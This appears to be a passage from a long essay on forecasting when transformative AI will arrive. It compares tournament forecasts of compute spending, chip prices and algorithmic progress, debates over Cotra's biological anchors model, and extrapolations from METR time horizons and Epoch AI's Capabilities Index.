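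The AI Impacts calculation is a good argument against one growth rate, but spending could still grow more slowly from $10 million to many billions before reaching the limit of any company's budget. The superforecasters' median grows by only about 9% a year, and a forecast of such slow growth needs a much stronger argument.

Some teams saw a shortage of training data as a reason to expect the trends to slow. One team concluded from DeepMind's Chinchilla results that there would not be enough text to train models with more than about 100 billion parameters, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. Another forecaster agreed that text was scarce but was unsure the problem would last, because developers could turn to video and other data.

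Teams also argued that falling chip prices and better algorithms would offset the growth in model size and keep costs level. That argument holds if developers aim for a fixed level of performance. If a better model earns more money, cheaper computation gives them a reason to buy more of it, so spending can rise even as prices fall. Epoch AI's data show that it had done so since 2010.

Two other arguments concerned the size of a single experiment. One forecaster expected companies to train the parts of an AI system separately and then combine them, so total spending could rise a great deal while each experiment stayed small. Another noted a general view that experiments should last no more than a few months, which limits their cost unless the company can keep adding chips. In either case, the largest experiment would be a poor guide to how much effort was going into AI.

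Forecasters who expected higher spending thought AI would attract more money as it created more value. They also cited competition among rich companies and a possible government project, perhaps as part of a rivalry between the United States and China. At the extreme, one forecaster thought AI might expand the economy so much that current limits on spending would no longer apply.

The argument that chip prices would fall more slowly was based on the fading of Moore's law, the long-running increase in the number of transistors on a chip. Teams expected physical limits and scarce materials to make further gains harder. They also worried about a war over Taiwan, since other countries might need decades to build up their own manufacturing. One forecaster suggested that chip makers would concentrate on faster memory instead. The price of a FLOP could then stop falling while computers kept becoming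 more useful, and price-performance would understate progress.

Some forecasters thought chip prices might return to their older pace of falling tenfold every four to eight years, because the pandemic had raised the cost of hardware and electricity and the recent trend was slow by historical standards. One team used a more cautious historical trend, a tenfold improvement each decade, but even that halves prices every three years, faster than the superforecasters' median. Another argument for cheaper chips was that optical or quantum computing might bring a sudden fall in prices.

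Some of the pessimism about prices came from faulty data. In one team, five of the eight forecasters had used such data, and many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article. They predicted prices for 2024 that were higher than buyers were already paying. The team pointed this out in its summary and warned that its forecast was unreliable at every date. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates had passed the superforecasters' 2024 medians for both price-performance and spending.

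Many participants extrapolated the measured trend in algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI's researchers had found a 44-fold gain between 2012 and 2019, and one team calculated that the same pace would bring the gain to 382-fold by 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030. Others expected a slowdown because progress had come in irregular jumps and because such high growth rates rarely last. They noted that OpenAI's public leaderboard for efficient classifiers had received no submissions, and that researchers seemed more interested in large models and accuracy. There might also be a minimum amount of computation that any good image classifier needs.

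These are strong reasons to expect slow progress on a neglected benchmark, but weaker reasons to expect it in AI as a whole, because the researchers who lost interest in ImageNet were often working on language models. One team also thought that developers would put more effort into efficiency once they could no longer get enough compute. If so, efficiency gains would partly offset a slowdown in spending or chips, and forecasters should not assume that all three trends will slow together.

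### What the forecasts do to the dates

Hadshar ran Cotra's model with three sets of the tournament's numbers. The table shows the probability that a developer could afford the compute for transformative AI by each year.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Implied median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters' medians | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
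| Most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The aggressive case combines the superforecasters' lowest plausible chip prices with their highest plausible spending and algorithmic progress. Its probability for 2050 is still 14 percentage points below Cotra's.

The growth of spending made the biggest difference, followed by the fall in chip prices. Faster algorithmic progress did little to offset them, probably because Cotra had capped the total gain from algorithms. If the compute requirement halves every 1.6 years, each of her anchors reaches its cap in about 11 to 27 years. After that, the date depends entirely on chips and spending, where the superforecasters expected slow growth. Hadshar also tried a halving time of 2.72 years, to allow for general abilities roughly as Cotra had, and the results hardly changed.

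The tournament's experts gave inputs around an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's, but their medians led to similar dates. Their most aggressive forecasts gave a 51% chance by 2050, slightly above hers. Only 14 to 21 experts answered these questions, and no more than six of them specialised in AI.

In a companion analysis, Hadshar put the forecasts for spending and algorithms into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. The superforecasters' inputs moved its median from 2036 to 2065, and the experts' moved it to 2052. (Epoch AI later changed the model, which moved its own median to 2029.) The same forecasts had given the superforecasters a date about 25 years later in Cotra's model. The dates differ partly because the Direct Approach has a different compute requirement, and partly because the analysis kept Epoch AI's own assumptions about chips, since the tournament's price question did not match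 them.

Spending again had the largest effect. The superforecasters' range for its growth was 6.4% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI at first used 34% to 91%. Algorithms mattered nearly as much this time. The superforecasters' range for algorithmic progress was 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, below both ranges Hadshar reports for Epoch AI (0.21 to 0.65 and 0.35 to 0.75). So whether the superforecasters look optimistic or pessimistic about algorithms depends on whose numbers theirs are compared with.

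### Why the superforecasters expected even later dates

The superforecasters did not believe either model's result. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they gave a median probability of 3.75% for transformative AI by 2070. Cotra's model gives about 35% with their own inputs, and the Direct Approach gives 53%.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. The survey defined transformative AI as a rise in world output of more than 15% in a single year, whereas Cotra's model calculates when somebody could afford the necessary training run. But the survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as either cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation, and the superforecasters gave it only a 13% chance by 2070. Slow trends alone cannot explain these numbers, because the models had already accounted for them. The superforecasters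 must also have thought that the models underestimated the compute required, or that compute alone would not be enough.

Their answers varied with the wording of the question. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, more than they gave for AGI by 2070 in the final survey. They also put the chance of 15% growth at 3.75% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, although the longer period includes the shorter one. These inconsistencies are a reason not to rely on the exact figure of 3.75%, but they are too small to explain a ninefold difference from Cotra's model.

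### The case for a slowdown in 2026

Forecasters who expect the trends to slow now argue that spending on training has risen so much that further growth will soon run into limits on money, electricity and chips. They no longer need to claim that spending has already stalled.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results of the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The median expert on the panel of 339 expected private investment in AI to rise from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030, or about 12% a year. This is weak evidence about training budgets, because the figures may leave out listed companies' internal spending and the cost of building data centres.

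The panel's forecast for electricity is more useful. The median expert expected AI to use 7% of American electricity by 2030, up from about 1%, and 12% by 2040. AI's share would grow sevenfold in roughly five years, then less than double in the next ten, which suggests that the current expansion will continue for several years before slowing sharply.

In a later Forecasting Research Institute survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panel members forecast the total capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres (sites on the scale of 100 megawatts), which was 36 gigawatts in 2024. The median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 and the median superforecaster 86, both within the International Energy Agency's range of 62 to 108. Some participants saw the construction boom as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in enough revenue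 to justify it.

Growth from 36 to 92 gigawatts is a factor of 2.6. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year over the same six years, it would increase by a factor of about 15,600. More efficient chips, moving capacity from other uses to AI, and devoting a larger share of it to one training run would together have to provide the remaining factor of about 6,000. A forecaster who accepts the panel's numbers for power should therefore expect growth in training compute to slow before 2030 unless all three increase very quickly.

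The growth in training costs can also be checked against market forecasts. S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) put revenue from AI infrastructure at $337 billion in 2025 and expected it to pass $1 trillion a year by the end of the decade. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million, according to Epoch AI. If that cost grew 3.5-fold a year, as it has for the largest runs since 2020, it would reach about $920 billion in 2030. One company's final runs would then cost nearly as much as the whole market S&P Global expects, which also includes the infrastructure for serving customers. At 2.4-fold a year, the longer-run rate since 2016, the cost would be about $96 billion. The market forecast is incompatible with the faster rate lasting until 2030, but it leaves room for spending to grow far more than the superforecasters of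 2022 expected.

Chip supply is harder to project. The danger the tournament teams saw in Taiwan remains, because factories there make most of the world's leading AI chips. A war there would cut supply suddenly, so it belongs in a forecast as a separate risk, not as a reason to expect growth to slow gradually.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown for another reason. He has argued in a series of essays that AI improves steadily only because developers increase its inputs exponentially. He worries that each further increase in compute will bring less improvement for the money, even if companies can still pay for it. In February 2026, he expected a small slowdown that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+" (Tremlett and Ord (2026), in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*).

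Ord's timing depends on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. Companies could at first expand this stage cheaply because it used little compute compared with the initial training on text. Ord thought it could grow about tenfold before it used as much compute as the initial training. Another tenfold increase looked feasible because OpenAI had already used about ten times more compute for GPT-4.5. Beyond that, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply the whole training budget by nearly ten.

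Ord also thought that companies were getting better results by letting models compute for longer on each task, at rapidly rising cost. Scores on tests that ignore cost, including time horizons, could therefore keep improving after the economics had worsened. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so gains on such tests may also overstate progress elsewhere. He roughly estimated that increasing compute might matter about half as much as before. He acknowledged that a new method, or the large supply of chips already on order, could delay the slowdown.

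A participant in the discussion answered with OpenAI's case for continued growth, which is that better models attract more customers, whose payments finance the next increase in compute. Whether this can continue depends on how much more people will pay for a better model. If a model that can handle tasks twice as long is worth twice as much, revenue will fall behind whenever doubling the task length more than doubles the cost. The participant considered that assumption too simple. A model that can complete an entire project may be worth far more than one that can do only half of it, because the customer no longer needs a person to finish the work. Ord's argument is therefore much weaker if completing longer tasks opens up large new markets than if the value of AI rises slowly with ability.

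Superforecasters now expect AGI much earlier than the tournament's participants did. In the spring of 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median year for it is 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. Together, these answers imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2047, whereas superforecasters in 2022 gave 13% by 2070. Some of the difference may come from the new definition, which is easier to meet in one respect because it covers only non-physical work. But superforecasters who answered the same question in both 2025 and 2026 also raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040. They raised it by 0.39 levels on a ten-level scale, about twice as much as the experts who answered in both years.

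## The view that the trends do not determine the date

Some researchers think the date of human-level AI depends on when somebody finds the right methods, and that charts of prices and spending give little information about when that will happen. They reject the premise that enough effective compute would produce human-level AI, which most forecasters accept, whether they multiply the trends or expect them to slow. Yudkowsky made the best-known case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary debate between himself and several forecasters. One character speaks for Open Philanthropy and defends Cotra's model.

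### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky starts with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec had studied the retina and estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010, and they did in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. The Open Philanthropy character replies that Moravec forgot about training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system. Yudkowsky thinks this misses the larger problem, which is that Moravec could not have known the field would adopt methods that need training. In 1988 a chess program searched through possible moves, and most AI had no separate training phase. Cotra likewise could not know what would replace the methods of 2020.

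In Yudkowsky's account, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power an AI would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the available computing power. The amount needed falls as knowledge grows, so the two lines must cross eventually, but nobody knows how high the amount needed is or how steeply it falls. He illustrates this with a joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if that were exactly true, nobody could work out when the world would end, because nobody knows what the minimum is today.

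Cotra used biological anchors to estimate how much computation advanced AI would require. Yudkowsky objects that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive once computers could draw 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy very differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because nobody understands the details.

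Karnofsky answered, in a passage Astral Codex Ten quotes, that he would take a forecast based on electricity use seriously if the evidence for it were as good as the evidence for computation. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more electricity, show insect-like abilities when it used roughly as much power as an insect, and be approaching the power use of the human brain. He thought AI's progress had followed this kind of pattern with computation. That is a good reason to treat computation differently from electricity, but it does not show that the pattern continues up to human ability.

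### Running the efficiency trend backwards

Cotra's model allows for better methods by assuming that the compute requirement halves about every two to three years. Yudkowsky tested this assumption by applying it to older methods. If new methods only reduce the compute needed for a given result, older methods should be able to achieve the same result with more compute.

Cotra's rate implies that the methods of 2017 could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the compute and without the transformer, the network design that GPT models use. It also implies that the methods of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much compute as DeepMind's AlphaGo, and could have matched anything deep learning could do in 2021 with about 50 times the compute.

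Yudkowsky thought these results were absurd. In 2006 researchers were only beginning to train networks with more than a few layers, and making a network wider did not help much. The winners of a 2007 Netflix contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 separate models, because there was no standard way to turn much more compute into a better answer.

One reply to this test is that every method has a range in which more compute helps. Mark Xu, a commenter quoted by Astral Codex Ten, suggested that old and new methods perform similarly within the old method's range, but that beyond it the new method keeps improving while the old one hardly does. A smooth trend could then describe the best method at each level of compute, even though no single method follows the whole trend. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, doubted that the relationship between compute and performance would stay smooth across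 very different methods.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped Cotra with her report, compared Fritz, the computer chess champion of 1995, with a program about 20 years newer. The newer program could have won in 1995 with about 50 times less compute, so the compute needed halved every 3.5 years. Newer hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a thousandfold. But Christiano added that the comparison looks very different at modern levels of performance, because it is basically impossible to scale the old algorithms up that far.

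Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how little compute new methods need to match an old result. Cotra needed to know how much compute the methods of 2020 would need to do something nobody had done. Yudkowsky's test is a strong objection to using the usual measurement to answer Cotra's question.

The growth of compute may still be informative. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that new methods tend to appear once researchers have enough compute to develop them, because more compute allows more experiments and makes methods that need a lot of it more attractive. He added that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few orders of magnitude. If Shulman is right, a forecaster can use compute to predict discoveries without knowing what they will be. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, replied that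 software might still change the hardware requirement by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less predictably than hardware improves.

### Why Yudkowsky expected AI sooner

If the date depends on unknown discoveries, it could be late as well as early. The Open Philanthropy character in Yudkowsky's dialogue asks whether Cotra's calculation at least provides a soft upper bound. The reasoning can be written as:

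arrival date = the earlier of (the date present methods succeed, the date a new method succeeds)

If present methods would succeed by 2050, a new method could only bring the date forward. But Yudkowsky doubted that present methods would succeed at all. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. In that case, present methods would never succeed, and the date would depend entirely on when a new method did.

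The character points out that Yudkowsky cannot reject the upper bound and also say that Cotra's date is predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that". He thinks her method gives very little information about the date. For separate reasons, he expects AI to arrive sooner than her date.

Yudkowsky's main reason is that researchers look for the method that needs the least computation and rarely lose what they have learned. In 1960 the best available plan, even with unlimited computing power, might have been to rerun evolution, which would take around 10⁴³ operations. By 2020 researchers had gradient descent, which trains a network through many small corrections, and Yudkowsky estimated that this had reduced the computation needed by ten orders of magnitude. He expected later methods to move further towards the amount that a single brain uses. He did not put much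 weight on this argument, and offered it mainly to people who insisted on biological anchors. He declined to publish a probability distribution, but acknowledged that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

Astral Codex Ten raises a difficulty for this view. Moravec's forecast was too early, and deep learning turned out to need more computation than he had allowed for. Someone who learned only from his mistake would expect Cotra's forecast to be too early as well. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, because the true requirement can fall as researchers find better methods, even while estimates of it rise as forecasters discover computation they had left out. But his argument implies only that the true requirement falls over time, so it cannot show that Cotra's estimate was too high to begin with.

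### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky answered that most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made, such as that developers would use the deep learning of 2020. She had argued that by the time they could afford one route to transformative AI, somebody would probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one. On its own, this reasoning makes her dates too late, but she thought the model also left out obstacles that would cause delay, so she treated the result as a rough central estimate.

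He also described the model as one influence on a forecaster's view. His own median was about 2060, but he knew people who had read the same report and expected transformative AI within 15 years. He did not think people who had independent reasons to expect an early date should change their minds because of the model.

Karnofsky's defence answers the charge that Cotra ignored new methods, but it leaves open whether her calculation is an upper bound. He thought that something fairly close to GPT's design, with decades of further ideas and better training environments, would probably be enough. Yudkowsky thought it probably would not, and neither had a measurement that could settle the matter. The defence also supports an upper bound better than a median. To turn the bound into a central estimate, Cotra had to judge how far the obstacles left out of her calculation offset the shortcuts it also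 omitted.

Karnofsky was less confident than Yudkowsky that a new approach would take over by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade. The field had changed direction more often before 2012, but he thought that was probably because it was making less progress then.

The two also disagreed about the record of past forecasts. Yudkowsky noted that Cotra's median was 30 years away, and cited a rule, which he credits to Charles Platt, that forecasts always put AI 30 years away. Matthew Barnett, who later worked on Epoch AI's Direct Approach, compared the rule with a collection of past forecasts. When he excluded predicted dates after 2100, the trend fitted the rule fairly well, with a median of 25 years. Karnofsky thought the full data fitted the rule poorly. He added that if AI arrived between 2025 and 2040, Moravec's forecast would look impressive compared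 with the common belief in 1988 that AI was nowhere near.

### Nostalgebraist's objection

The blogger nostalgebraist made a different criticism, which does not depend on a new paradigm. Astral Codex Ten summarises it as the claim that Cotra's model is a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computers improve for long enough, they will meet any requirement, even one based on rerunning evolution, so the detailed work on anchors matters much less than it seems to.

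Nostalgebraist changed Cotra's hardware forecast to see how much depended on it. With the original forecast, the chance that the compute for transformative AI will be affordable by 2100 is 78%. It falls to 52% if chips only improve by a factor of nearly a thousand, and to 34% if they don't improve at all. Nostalgebraist attributed the remaining 34% to the forecast for algorithms.

Cotra had acknowledged that little evidence supported that forecast. Besides the OpenAI study of image classifiers, she knew of only one systematic attempt, made in 2013, to measure gains in algorithmic efficiency. She had not examined it in detail and relied on Christiano's view of what it implied.

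These results make more sense given that Cotra spread her probability over about 20 orders of magnitude of compute, so each tenfold improvement in chips adds roughly six to nine percentage points. The hardware assumption matters a great deal for the end of the century but much less for the next 10 or 20 years, when chips have less time to improve. Astral Codex Ten defends the model by comparing the assumption that chips will keep improving to other background assumptions, such as that no meteor will hit the Earth. Someone who accepts the assumption still has to calculate a date, and the model does that. Because Cotra stated the assumption openly, nostalgebraist could remove it and see what changed.

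However, a forecaster can state an assumption and still leave doubts about it out of the result. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra used a wide distribution for the compute requirement but single estimates for chip prices, algorithms and spending, so her final probabilities leave out much of her uncertainty. The comment's author saw about an 80% chance that her hardware milestones are too optimistic, and thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away both before and after reading her report. A reader added that more uncertainty would also raise the probability of AI by 2030, since it widens the distribution on both sides. Critics who call a model overconfident therefore cannot assume that a better one would give a later date.

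Another reader questioned whether chips could improve for so long. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, much faster than the world economy grows. One that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion, so at that rate, by about 2080 a single factory would cost as much as the world produces in a year. Newer factories are far more productive, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady. But if the money for larger factories runs out, smaller ones may not produce chips as cheaply. Long-run hardware forecasts therefore depend on economic growth as well as engineering.

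Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review concludes that nostalgebraist was right about how much could depend on one or two weak inputs, but that the weak input turned out to be the algorithmic forecast.

### Whether present methods are enough

Sceptics today argue that present methods will not reach human-level ability however cheap compute becomes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and one of the best-known sceptics, argues that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In Xu's terms, the range in which these models benefit from more compute would end before they reached that level. Falling prices would then help developers reach the end of that range sooner but would not take them past it.

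The main candidate for a new paradigm since 2021 is the reasoning model, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Astral Codex Ten identifies a change in the growth of time horizons around 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation on each answer. It does not count this as the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted. The effect was probably too small to matter much across the many orders of magnitude in Cotra's model, and it involved a quantity she was not measuring.

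There is also a case for counting it. If models can improve this way without larger training runs, as GPT-5 probably did, training compute predicts ability less well, and Cotra's method depends on that prediction. Yudkowsky's threshold was also fairly low. He wrote that even a better way of training a network in specialised parts would invalidate Cotra's calculation if it cut costs by more than half in two years.

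Reasoning models may meet that standard in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. They differ from earlier language models much less than AlphaGo differed from the methods of 2006, because they are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent. A forecaster can treat the improvement as a jump in efficiency and keep using the effective compute equation, but the equation leaves out the computation that has moved from training to use. Yudkowsky's guess that GPT models would stop improving remains untested, because developers added reasoning training long before anyone had scaled up an ordinary language model to the size of a brain.

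Yudkowsky and the sceptics can agree that human-level AI needs a new method but disagree about the date, because they expect the search to take different lengths of time. If researchers have a 10% chance of finding the method each year, the median wait is less than seven years. If the chance is 2%, the median wait is about 34 years. Yudkowsky emphasises how eagerly researchers look for cheaper methods, and thinks some may already have promising ideas that outsiders have not heard of. A sceptic who expects a late date must think the missing ideas are harder to find, or will take a long time to develop once found.

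Yudkowsky also allowed that present methods might succeed early, writing that if AI arrived by 2025, it might well use technology similar to that of 2021. In his view, then, AI could arrive early either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found a new method. According to Astral Codex Ten, the first is happening. Sceptics who rule out present methods are left with the second. Even then, cheaper compute could bring the date forward if Shulman is right that it helps researchers find new methods, and a slowdown in spending could delay the discovery.

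## The view that results should be extrapolated instead of inputs

Forecasters can avoid much of the dispute over inputs and methods by measuring what models can do and extrapolating the trend. Most tests cover too narrow a range of difficulty for this, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. By 2025 researchers had two scales that could compare models released years apart: the time horizon, from the non-profit evaluator METR, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

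### Time horizons

METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a person needs, at which the predicted chance is 50%.

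The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster than people. It is also an average, and a model's success can vary a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

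*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Later measurements support the faster rate. Poleg's chart of METR's results, with data to April 2026, gives a doubling time of 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. At the slower rate, the horizon grows 3.8-fold a year and would go from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours in about 21 months. At the faster rate, it grows 7.1-fold a year and would take about 14 months.

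In May 2026, METR published a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Long tasks are scarce because somebody has to spend days completing each one to time it. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and doubled the number that take eight hours or more, but it still had only 31 of them. Once a model can do most of those, its estimated horizon depends heavily on a few failures and on the shape of the fitted curve.

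METR (2026) found in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. This error is small for a forecaster, since it amounts to at most six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 129 days. An error in the growth rate would matter much more.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model family whose time horizon was rising through the 2-to-30-minute range would have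 seemed to improve unusually fast.

Horizons also vary by kind of work. METR (2026) found similar horizons in mathematics, but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, so if horizons for both kinds of work grow at the same rate, computer use is two to three and a half years behind.

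METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

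Data from inside companies show the same weakness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents still failed slightly more than half of the shorter tasks in October. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. He points out that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

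The case is clearer for the level than for the growth rate. OpenAI's agents did better on four- to eight-hour tasks in October than on two- to four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could handle at that lower standard of reliability had at least doubled in seven months.

### The Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines results from many existing tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they applied to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They looked for the values that best fit one equation:

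score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability and D is the difficulty of the test. α sets how quickly scores on that test rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Two models scored on different tests can still be compared through other models scored on both. The equation doesn't include dates or compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

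The ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the line by three years gives a score of 4.4 in October 2028. To interpret this score, Ho and colleagues compared the index with METR's horizons and found that the two were closely correlated (R² = 0.85). By their conversion, the horizon doubles every four to five months and reaches 17 weeks in October 2028 (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). These appear to be weeks of 168 hours, because their formula converts a score of 4.4 to roughly 1,900 hours, about a person's working year.

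They also tested the method on past data. A straight line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when reasoning models arrived. When they allowed the line to bend, the best fit showed the pace of progress nearly doubling around April 2024. However, the same procedure produced a false speed-up 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. The bend is more believable because METR's horizons also began growing faster in 2024.

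### What a forecaster gains and gives up

Extrapolating results requires fewer estimates than extrapolating inputs. Cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms all contributed to the abilities that METR and Epoch AI measured, so the trend in those measurements already includes their effects. A forecaster does not have to estimate how much computation the brain performs or how long better algorithms take to halve the compute needed for a given result, and can check the trend against new models within months.

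The forecaster still has to decide what score is enough. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, used a forecast of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of a company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. The forecast's two main forecasters were Eli Lifland, who thought this would require an 80% time horizon of ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic, who thought six weeks would be enough. Their thresholds differ by a factor of about 80, or 6.3 doublings, which would take between two and a little over three years at METR's measured rates. Cotra's anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude, which would take more than a decade to cover even if effective compute grew rapidly.

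This advantage lasts only as long as the trend does, because anyone who extends the curve assumes that compute will keep growing and algorithms will keep improving as they did while researchers were collecting the data. The assumption is easy to miss because it appears nowhere in the calculation. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast ignores what drives the trend, and that a slowdown in compute growth or research sped up by AI could make it wrong. Forecasters also can't use the past curve to estimate the effect of a slowdown, because compute grew rapidly throughout the period.

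### Putting compute back into the curve

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker built a model to estimate the effect of such a slowdown. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, they start with two relationships:

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and their product, A × C, is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. λ sets how much running more experiments helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

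If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. When a company also divides its research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, the two relationships combine into one:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45. A tenfold increase in training compute alone would therefore multiply the horizon by 2.8. They take λ/β, about 0.95, from earlier work on OpenAI. With that value, a tenfold increase in all research compute would eventually multiply the horizon by nearly eight, because larger experiments also lead to better algorithms.

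Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at roughly constant rates until 2025. In the model, this means that γ was also constant and the two growth rates are proportional. If compute growth slows from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year, which halves the orders of magnitude added each year, the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

The paper checks whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, straight lines with a shared slope fit the data well over about four orders of magnitude (R² = 0.91, or 0.95 after correcting for how efficiently each model used its training compute). The data level off somewhat at the top, and the test covers only two families. The paper describes the evidence as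 consistent with its theory but not decisive.

For their main scenario, they estimated OpenAI's research compute since 2018 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then added the company's spending projections to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its past rate and that growth after 2030 would continue at the pace of the last projected year. On these assumptions, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then slows.

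With the slowdown, AI that can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon is shorter when the slowdown begins and more of its growth to one month falls in the slow years. For the same reason, a slowdown can greatly delay distant milestones but hardly affects close ones.

The result is sensitive to the levelling off. If γ falls as compute grows, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven. The main scenario also takes OpenAI's projections as given. These are evidence about its own budget, but they provide little evidence about whether a competitor might spend more.

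The model leaves out any acceleration from AI doing research. It assumes that experiments limit algorithmic progress and that additional workers, human or artificial, would not help. This excludes a software-only loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms and the improved AI makes further discoveries, all on the same chips. The paper acknowledges this and offers the model only for the period before such a loop begins. In a variant that added human researchers, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slowed the horizon's growth by about 45%, close to the 50% in the original model. A much faster increase in AI labour could change that result.

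### Evidence that AI labour matters

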